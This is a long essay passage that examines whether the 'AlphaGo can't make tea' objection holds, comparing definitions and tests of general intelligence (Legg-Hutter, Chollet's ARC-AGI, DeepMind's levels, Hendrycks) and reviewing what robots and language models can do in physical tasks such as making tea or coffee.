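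Combining Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo would not make a general system, because the result could still do only three things, even with a dispatcher that sent each request to the right machine. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, imagines a system that can also add new services. Every task and every service would have a position in an abstract space, with similar tasks close together. A request to find vehicles in a photograph of a desert would go to the nearest service, perhaps one trained on city streets. The search would be quick, since existing software could already find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million points in milliseconds. If nothing suitable were nearby, the request would go to services that build new services, and they would train one to fill the gap.

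Drexler argued that a collection of AI services, including some that build other services, would itself be a general artificial intelligence, because it could develop and apply an indefinitely wide range of abilities. That seems right, since general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks. The generality would lie mostly in the services that build other services. In DeepMind's game research, people did that job by picking the next game, supplying the simulator and deciding what counted as a reward. Taking on a new task required DeepMind's staff and algorithms together, because none of the trained networks could do it alone.

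The blogger Scott Alexander put the case for Drexler's picture in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, while engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and they may do the same with mental abilities. But he doubted that every task can be split up this way. People planning a defence against a nuclear attack, for example, have few past cases to learn from and rely on common sense that draws on thousands of other subjects. By Alexander's account, Drexler agrees that some services would need this breadth but replies that they would still be services. That may answer worries about a machine with goals of its own, Drexler's main concern, but a service that reasons across thousands of subjects is already fairly general.

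In a review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models, a single general technology, turned out to provide translation, conversation, medical answers, programming and much else.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* explains the change with invented costs. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, so ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the same ten cost $1.009 trillion, and each further task adds only $1 billion. On this picture, "general intelligence" refers to one model's ability to transfer what it has learned to almost any task, and no longer to the whole collection of services.

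Drexler's picture has survived in another form. His later overview, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that systems with many components have become dominant. Hassabis also expects general models to call on specialised tools, so that a model that needs a protein's structure could use AlphaFold to predict it. The generality of such a combination lies in the general model, because the system would lose only one skill if AlphaFold were removed, whereas removing the general model would leave only a protein predictor that needs someone to supply a sequence.

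Tony Prescott, a professor of cognitive robotics at Sharkey's university, wants to join narrow systems for a different reason. According to the University of Sheffield's *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*, he argues that AI will match human intelligence only if several specialised AIs work together in a brain-like arrangement inside a robot. He says language models learn how words relate to one another but not how they relate to the world. In his view, connecting them to vision systems would help, and a body would let the combined system learn from experience.

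The comparison with the brain supports part of his view. People have general intelligence even though their brains have specialised regions, so a system made of narrow parts can be general if the parts are connected in the right way. His claim that such an arrangement is necessary is less well supported. He said that scientific discovery and aspects of creativity would stay out of reach until AI had a brain-like design. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which Gemini models write and improve computer programs, has since discovered a new way to multiply matrices, though it has no body and no brain-like design of the kind he describes.

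### What a narrow victory predicts

Alexander later argued in the Astral Codex Ten post that "narrow" and "general" are useful words but don't name two separate kinds of thing. He says that people who call AI narrow are thinking of a finished product, such as a formula that scores prisoners for parole. They are right that the formula will never become intelligent, but the procedure that learns such products can be broader. AlphaZero's procedure fits neither category. It could learn Go, chess and shogi, but not how to invent a rocket, because a program can't practise that by playing against itself. Alexander expects learning procedures to keep widening, from one board game to all of them, then to video games, to writing and art, and eventually to whole careers.

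One of Alexander's readers objected that his view puts all progress on a single line that ends in AGI. The best reason for that worry had appeared in Quanta within weeks of the match, in Nielsen (2016), *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* Nielsen was enthusiastic about AlphaGo because he saw it as part of a growing ability to build systems that capture intuition. But he warned that "intuition" covers many different mental activities, and a network that is good at one kind may be no good at another. Computers could already do logic, but adding AlphaGo's kind of intuition didn't mean that nothing was missing. The same reply applies to Alexander. There may be no sharp line between narrow and general systems, but it doesn't follow that the method behind the first few advances can produce the rest.

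Nielsen and Alexander were both partly right. Self-play alone worked for Go, other board games and, with MuZero, video games. But AI systems learned to write through a different kind of training on different data, so Nielsen's caution was justified on this point. Alexander was right that narrow systems could become general without a special added ingredient. Successive language models used much the same basic method at a larger scale, and each could do more kinds of task than the one before.

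The comparison with Deep Blue shows that AlphaGo's narrowness was a poor guide to what its method could later do. At the time of its victory, each machine could play only one game. Nielsen notes that Deep Blue's technology proved useful for little besides chess, but AlphaGo's method had spread to chess and shogi within two years and to dozens of video games within four. Asking only whether the machines could make tea would have missed this difference, because neither could. A more informative question would have been how much work people had to do to move the method to a new task. Deep Blue's method required new chips and a new evaluation formula, while AlphaZero's required a new set of rules and some days of computing.

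Some experts drew the right lesson from AlphaGo's win in 2016. *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the win showed existing methods to be more powerful than researchers had first thought, and that this made the question of AI's long-term outcome more urgent. But knowing that the method was general did not let anyone predict how fast AI would progress. Hassabis told his Oxford audience that human-level AI was decades away, and ten years later he wrote that it was "on the horizon".

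Sharkey's remark that AlphaGo could not make you a cup of tea was therefore accurate, but it was a poor reason to be calm about later systems. It is reassuring only if those systems will be as narrow as AlphaGo was, and the remark does not support that assumption. However, Sharkey also suggested that readers worry about their jobs, which makes sense only if he expected AI to spread well beyond Go.

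## How general intelligence is defined and measured

The third premise of the tea objection is that general intelligence must handle unfamiliar situations. This follows from any definition that includes new tasks, but such a definition can still leave open how many tasks a system must manage, how well it must do them, and how much practice it may have first. Researchers disagree about all three, and AlphaGo and Watson fall short of each definition for somewhat different reasons.

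### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people read so much into victories at games because they assume a machine that performs a task well has the wider competence they would expect of a person who did it equally well. Chess programs play better than any human, he writes in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), but they are nowhere near human competence at chess. They can't explain why certain kinds of move are good, so they can teach the game only as sparring partners.

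In a later essay, Brooks (2017) traces the mistake to our habit of inferring broader competence from a single performance, which works well with people. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we might also ask them how to pay for the bus. If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we expect them to know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce that caption without being able to answer either question.

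Language models that accept images can now answer these questions, so the example is out of date, but the argument still applies because it is about what we can infer from a single performance. People acquire their abilities together because they have the same kind of brain and broadly similar childhoods, but developers can give a machine one of these abilities without the others.

People also generalize from failures. If we ask a shop assistant for an electrical fitting and end up among the garden tools, Brooks notes, we won't ask the same person where to find the bathroom fixtures. Sharkey's remark sounds damning for a similar reason, because an adult who couldn't make a cup of tea, even after a demonstration, would probably have trouble with many other things. But with machines, inferring other failures from one failure is as unreliable as inferring other successes from one success. So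 Brooks's argument explains why AlphaGo's win was poor evidence of general intelligence, and it also counts against treating any single failure as proof that a machine lacks it. Judging how general a machine is requires testing it on many tasks and deciding how to combine the results.

### Adding up success in every environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the informal definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

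An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

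The agent's score is its success in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

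There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, if an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula that they give produces the same four numbers and continues with 58.

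A toy case with only three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3, shows what the weights do.

| Agent | Success in the first (weight 1/2) | Success in the second (weight 1/4) | Success in the third (weight 1/8) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generalist easily beats the specialist in the most complex environment but loses to it in the simplest. Breadth helps in this formula only because an agent that does fairly well in many environments usually collects more weight than one that does very well in a single environment.

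Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as their example of "a very specialised agent" and conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. Their measure gives simpler environments more weight, and chess is too complex for skill at it alone to earn a high score. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. They rank Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. That program would be hopeless at chess, where positions rarely repeat, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

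The same reasoning gives AlphaGo a very low score. Watson doesn't do much better despite its range of subjects, because it could succeed only in environments where the questions are in English, and describing English takes a great many bits. The result changes if the agent is the learning procedure instead of the finished program. AlphaZero's procedure could earn rewards in several games, though only after far more attempts than a person would need.

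These rankings depend on the weights, which are open to dispute. The length of the shortest program varies with the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most the length of a translating program, which they expect to be small. But a difference of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the toy case, a language that gave the third environment the shortest description and the first the longest would rank the other specialist highest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

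The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a test from the definition is not straightforward. The definition is most useful for comparing agents whose scores would be far apart, such as Deep Blue and a simple general learner.

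### Counting the practice

Legg and Hutter's formula also does not account for where an agent's abilities came from. A program that could not learn anything would still score very well if its designers had written in a good strategy for each of the simplest environments. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, centred his own definition on where skill comes from.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that skill by itself proves little about intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they want by writing in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Suppose a program stores an enormous table of game situations with a good action for each, and handles every new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough data it could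 master any video game, but nobody would think that enlarging the table made it more intelligent.

In simplified form, Chollet scores a system on a task by dividing the task's difficulty by the prior knowledge and experience the system used to learn it. Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 10. If the first used 5 units of knowledge and experience and the second used 1,000, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0.01. The full measure averages such scores over a wide range of tasks.

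This is why unlimited self-play, such as AlphaGo Zero's millions of games, counts against a system. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

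AlphaGo Zero's defenders could object that human beginners already have eyesight, a sense of space and years of experience with objects, while AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge into account, so the objection is fair by his standard. But nobody knows how many games of Go a human sense of space is equivalent to. We can be confident that people learn Go from fewer games, but less confident about how the two compare once the score includes what each started with.

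Chollet's definition also offers an answer to Sharkey's complaint about moving goalposts. We can safely assume that a chess master is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the master must have used a general ability to learn it. The assumption fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet concludes that a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. On this view, the critics who moved from chess to Go were not being unfair to the machines, but both games were the wrong kind of test. The view also attributes the intelligence behind Deep Blue to the engineers who built it.

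Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation handles new examples of a task it already knows, as AlphaGo does with new positions and Watson did with new clues. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in a kitchen it had never seen would show it. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 only living things had it.

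His account gives the third premise its strongest form because it defines intelligence as coping with the unfamiliar. That may go too far. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that such learning is one sign of intelligence. A retired surgeon who now learns slowly, for example, still knows how to judge a difficult case.

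Even Chollet doesn't require success in every unfamiliar situation. Human intelligence is general only over the range of things that matter to humans. For example, he points out that people find short routes through a set of points remarkably well, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might give every shape the colour of the dot inside it. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks draw on basic knowledge that Chollet thinks everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count, so knowing many facts is little help.

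| Test | People | Earlier AI result | Best result, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20%, winner of the 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grids | At least two testers solved every task | 37.6%, best commercial model in December 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games without instructions | People can solve every game | 0.43%, GPT-5.5 in May 2026 | 100% with an adapted setup |

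The human results for the first two tests come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the nonprofit that now runs them. The winner of the 2020 contest relied on brute-force search through possible programs. Five years later, according to ARC Prize (2025), the best entry in a contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, and the best commercial model did better but cost eleven times as much per task. The November 2026 figures are for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest language model, and come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Models from Google and Anthropic scored within a few points of it.

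ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the closest of the three to the unfamiliar situations in the tea objection. The system starts a simple game with no instructions. It has to explore, discover what its actions do, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people who have also never seen the game. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that each model scored less than half a per cent.

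In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two differ. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses features the developer designed for its own model, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress the record of a long game.

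The adapted figure is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since people can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The adaptation also contains no information about any particular game, unlike the aids that people had written for specific games earlier in the year. The Decoder reported that, with one of those aids, the model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a game that the aid's makers knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. In that case most of the relevant intelligence belonged to the makers, much as Chollet says of Deep Blue. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and it now publishes both scores.

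Astra learned new games more efficiently than the typical human by the test's own measure, using fewer actions on 96% of levels. The human baseline came from tests with about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

In a further experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. Some of the tools it built for these games were search algorithms. This is a counterexample to the second premise, that search within fixed rules cannot handle unfamiliar situations. The search worked in new games because Astra had first discovered the rules, which DeepMind's engineers had to supply for AlphaGo.

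OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on this model as the point when AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not accept that it proved AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related problem with Chollet's approach, that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a system that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. Both papers question the step from performance to competence, as Brooks does.

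### Grading depth and breadth separately

A single score for intelligence does not distinguish a system that does one thing brilliantly from one that does many things passably. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) therefore grades a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill, and separately labels the system narrow or general.

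"Competent" means at least as good as the middle of that group, "expert" means the top 10%, "exceptional" the top 1%, and "superhuman" better than everyone. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. To count as general, a system must reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and these must include learning new skills. So this definition includes the third premise too. Physical skill would make a system more general, but Morris and colleagues don't require it. They also ignore how a system produces its results, so AlphaGo's grade doesn't depend on whether it used brute force.

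*Levels of AGI* classes Deep Blue and AlphaGo as exceptional narrow AI and AlphaZero as superhuman narrow AI, presumably because Lee Sedol won a game against AlphaGo. It classes Watson as only competent narrow AI. That seems low for a machine that beat the two best *Jeopardy!* players, but the table lists Watson with voice assistants such as Siri, so the entry may refer to IBM's later products. The paper describes its placements as approximate. A high grade can also hide a weakness, such as the trouble the Go program KataGo has with rings of stones.

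Morris and colleagues classified the 2023 versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". Other researchers had argued that these models were already AGI because they could discuss so many subjects and carry out so many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a system is unreliable at much of what it attempts.

Current models can do far more than AlphaGo or Watson. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes tests in which models complete legal assignments, build financial spreadsheets, and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. But it mostly compares models with other models, while DeepMind's levels of AGI require a comparison with skilled people on most cognitive tasks. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), argues that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and lack robust human comparisons.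 It proposes a list of cognitive abilities on which to compare AI systems with people.

Labelling systems as either narrow or general also hides differences in how general they are. Watson could name rivers, novelists and chemical elements, while AlphaGo could only play Go, but both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing.

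### Matching a person, or everyone

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and quality of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. It takes its list of abilities from the theory behind most modern human intelligence tests. The list has ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each area contributes up to 10% of a total score, and an AI must score 100% to count as AGI.

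GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only 4 of a possible 10 percentage points for visual processing. Both models scored 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what has been learned. For "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve problems that can't be solved from habit and prior learning, GPT-4 scored 0% and GPT-5 scored 7%.

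This last area is closest to the third premise, but it makes up only a tenth of the total, so GPT-4 was able to reach 27% without any credit for solving new problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, raises a similar objection about memory, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. The objection applies more to the percentage than to the definition, because a system that completely lacks some ability can still score 57% but not 100%.

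On this scale AlphaGo would score about zero because it cannot take in any of the questions. Watson might earn a few points for general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure how well a system thinks rather than the quality of its motors and cameras.

Hassabis sets a much higher standard. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes a conversation at Davos in January 2026 in which he said that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He included the ability to come up with a theory like Einstein's general relativity or to found a new kind of art as Picasso did. He also asked for physical intelligence, such as that of elite athletes. He thought the systems of the time were nowhere near this and put AGI five to ten years away, though a few months later he said it would come around 2030.

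No single person could pass this test. Hassabis would presumably reply that he is describing what human brains can achieve, and that Einstein and Picasso had the same kind of brain as everyone else. The test makes sense as a goal for research, but as a way to judge whether one machine has general intelligence, it is stricter than any we apply to people.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, says he shares Hassabis's definition. He also co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which excludes physical skill. He has therefore endorsed two definitions that differ on whether making tea is relevant.

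AlphaGo and Watson fall well short of general intelligence on all five accounts, each of which gives some weight to handling unfamiliar situations. The third premise is therefore sound if it means a reasonable range of unfamiliar situations, not every one. The accounts differ much more over current language models. In the table, the levels assigned to AlphaGo and Watson come from Morris and colleagues, and the other placements are inferred from each definition.

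| Account | What it measures | AlphaGo | Watson | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Success in all environments, with more weight on simple ones | Very low | Very low | Probably much higher, but nobody can calculate it |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Low, since it needed millions of games to learn one | Low, since engineers built it for one kind of question | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people in most levels of ARC-AGI-3 |
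| Morris and colleagues | Performance and breadth, graded separately | Exceptional, narrow | Competent, narrow | Emerging AGI in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match with an educated adult in ten areas | About 0% | A few per cent at most | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| Hassabis | Everything that human minds and bodies can do | Fails | Fails | Not yet, in his view in January 2026 |

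## What making a cup of tea tests, and what robots can now do

Definitions of general intelligence differ on whether physical skill counts, but much of what it takes to make tea in a stranger's house has little to do with physical skill.

### What the job demands

A guest who offers to make the tea has to find the kitchen and then the kettle, which may be electric or sit on a gas hob. Some households have a boiling-water tap instead. If there is a kettle, the guest fills it, puts it on to boil and looks for mugs and tea, which are usually in closed cupboards. Mugs tend to be near the kettle or the sink, so a sensible person looks there first. The cupboard doors may open with a push or have child locks. The guest then has to pour the boiling water into the mug without spilling it and take the teabag out after a few minutes.

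Noticing that there is no milk is harder than noticing a kettle, because there is nothing to see. The guest has to expect milk, look in the places where it could be, and conclude that the household has run out. They can then ask whether their host would like the tea black. Asking is part of the skill, since searching the kitchen won't reveal whether someone takes sugar.

A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A language model can list every step above without being able to lift a kettle, and a factory arm can lift kettles without detecting that they are empty.

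### How errors build up

Suppose making a cup of tea takes 20 steps, a robot completes each step independently with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ruins the tea. The robot's chance of making the tea is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 82%. To succeed nine times out of ten, the robot would need about 99.5% per step.

People fumble steps too, but they usually notice and try again. If a robot with a 95% chance of completing a step can detect a failure and repeat the step once, its chance of success rises to 99.75%, because both attempts would have to fail. Some mistakes, such as dropping the mug or pouring boiling water on someone's hand, allow no second attempt. The last column of the table assumes that two of the 20 steps can't be retried.

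| Success per step | No retries | One retry on every step | One retry on 18 of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 98% |

The ability to recover therefore matters more than a few extra points of accuracy. But retries help less in practice than they do here, because failures tend to repeat. A robot that can't make out a glass mug on a pale worktop will probably miss it the second time too.

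Tests of whole jobs give results much like this arithmetic. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports the first results of Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November 2026. In this test, language models control simulated robots through complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café, where an early mistake can make later steps impossible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best on short tasks, completing 46 of 80 that started from a prepared position. It completed five of 16 whole jobs when it could steer free-floating grippers, but none when it had to control a simulated robot's arms and joints. The other eight models also completed none with the robot body. At a success rate of 46 in 80, four independent steps in a row would all succeed only about 11% of the time.

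### Why an easy job is hard for a machine

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is fairly easy to bring a computer up to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the same pattern as "easy things are hard", and it is now known as Moravec's paradox.

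In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) sets out Moravec's explanation that the large parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement evolved over about a billion years. Deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top, and it works only because these older parts support it. We are mostly unaware of what the older parts do, so perceiving and moving feel effortless. Nobody can explain how they close their fingers around a mug in the way a chess player can explain the rules of chess and some of the reasons for a move.

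Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns that people misjudge AI because they rely on their own sense of what is difficult. When DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", she asked, "Challenging for whom?" She cites Gary Marcus's example of charades, which children can play but which was far beyond any AI system of the time. Her warning applies equally to the popular complaint that a machine "couldn't even" make tea, because making tea is easy only for creatures with our evolutionary history.

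Machines have also become much better at conversation since she wrote. In 2021 she listed it among the hardest challenges, and language models now do it routinely. Moravec's explanation doesn't obviously predict that machines would learn to converse before they learned to pick things up, unless that is because language is recent by evolutionary standards. Another explanation is that people had already written an enormous amount of text for machines to learn from, but had made no comparable record of how they use their hands. In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Xinrui Bi of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot says robots cannot yet run fully on their own at scale because there isn't enough data. Companies have started to film people cooking at home and working in textile workshops. If Bi is right, robots should improve as these recordings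 accumulate.

The best-known hot-drink test uses coffee. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) reports that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in 2007 that robots would "never" make a cup of coffee. He didn't think a robot could work out an unfamiliar coffee machine, as a person can. In the usual version of the test, a machine has to enter an ordinary American home, find the coffee, the water and a mug, and brew a cup.

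Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, used tea as his example in a 2018 talk on Robohub, referring to Wozniak. He argued that thinking includes the largely unconscious thinking needed to make a pot of tea, and that AI's founders had expected this to be the easy part. He did not treat making tea as a measure of intelligence, and he rejected the idea of a single scale on which animals and machines have more or less of it. Instead, he proposed four separate kinds of intelligence, one of which lies in the form of the body. He named Google's search engine, which could not make tea, as his candidate for the most advanced AI of 2018.

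### A fairer version of the test

Taken literally, the tea test fails people who plainly have general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking was almost completely paralysed for most of his career, so he could not have made a cup of tea. He could have told someone else how to make one, which would have shown all the understanding the task requires.

Machines that plainly lack general intelligence can also pass the test. The Teasmade, a bedside alarm clock sold in Britain since the 1930s, boils water and pours it over the tea before its owner gets up. A more recent example is ADAM, a robot barista that Fortune (2023) visited at a coffee bar in New York. ADAM made drinks at a fixed station in a bar built around it, while employees did what it could not. The owner said the bar still needed humans "to support the whole thing."

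People who use the tea example probably mean a test in which the system has to make tea in a kitchen that neither it nor its makers have seen. A machine built to make tea, such as a Teasmade, would not count. The system gets no training for that kitchen and no special training in making tea, though it may have general knowledge, as a human guest would. It can act through any kind of body, or through a helper who follows its instructions exactly.

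Because the kitchen is unknown, engineers cannot prepare its layout in advance. The ban on special training excludes skill gained by practising the task, which Chollet says proves little about intelligence. The choice of body or helper means a system no longer fails just for lacking hands. The test then measures the ability to work out what to do in an unfamiliar place, notice when a plan has failed, and change it.

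The helper has to follow instructions literally. A friendly person told to "get a mug" will search the cupboards unprompted, doing the part that was meant to test the machine. AlphaGo and Watson would fail even with the most generous helper, since neither can give instructions.

Some people have tried this version at home. In the LessWrong forum post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person walks around a flat, sending photographs to Anthropic's model Claude and following its instructions. A reader who repeated the test with later models found that they had better vision but still reasoned badly. One model repeatedly told the reader to press the wrong button to turn on an espresso machine. When the machine stayed off, the model suggested reporting the fault to the owner, although the reader owned it. Another reader tried Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, and reported no real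 mistakes.

These are single runs by enthusiasts who decided for themselves what counted as a pass, so they show little about reliability. But they suggest that by 2025 a language model could sometimes guide a person around an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Whether understanding needs a body

Some researchers would say that the helper version removes the part of the test that matters, which is acting physically on the world. Mitchell counts the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies in AI. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave this belief its classic form when they hypothesized that a system of the same general kind as a digital computer has everything general intelligence requires. Mitchell compares today's neural networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data and puts out instructions without acting on the world.

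The rival view, embodied cognition, holds that concepts depend on perception, action and emotion, so the brain and body think together. Mitchell cites findings that the brain structures behind thought are richly connected to those that control the senses and movement, and that abstract thinking uses the brain's maps of the body. Everyday phrases such as "grasping an idea" and "feeling close to a friend" also suggest this link. On this view, a system that has never handled a kettle lacks something it cannot get from reading about kettles. Jean-Christophe Baillie's claim that there is no AI without robotics belongs to the same tradition.

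This evidence is about human minds. Human brains evolved to move bodies, so it would be surprising if thought reused none of that machinery, but a system with a different history might reach the same abilities in another way. Even in people, understanding depends only partly on the body. In 2016 the psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that people born without arms or with severely shortened ones could perceive and understand hand actions as well as anyone else. An embodiment theorist can reasonably answer that these people still had eyes, faces and the rest of a body, but this supports only the weaker claim that a mind needs some contact with the world, not the claim that understanding an action takes experience of performing it.

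Language models pose a newer problem for the theory. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one of its employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm with a set of paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good. Earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions for a separate robot program to carry out, but Astra could specify the gripper's exact positions. It seems to have acquired a usable sense of space without growing up in a body.

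Defenders of embodiment could call this borrowed experience, since people with bodies wrote the text and took the photographs that such models learn from. They could also point out that Astra has to pause for seconds before each movement and reacts poorly to sudden changes. These limits affect the fast, unconscious control that Moravec thought hardest to reproduce, but they are less convincing as evidence that the model doesn't understand what a kettle is for.

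### Staged demonstrations

Robots have served drinks in public for years, often with a person steering them from out of sight (teleoperation). Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks to guests at a company event in October 2024. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says it is pretty clear that people were controlling them, because Tesla's hardware was good enough to tend bar but its software wasn't. The Straits Times reports that a person off to the side was steering 1X's home robot, Neo, at its launch in October 2025. Such events show that a robot's arms and hands can do the job, but they aren't evidence of its intelligence. The use of an operator perhaps suggests that the makers didn't trust the robot to act alone.

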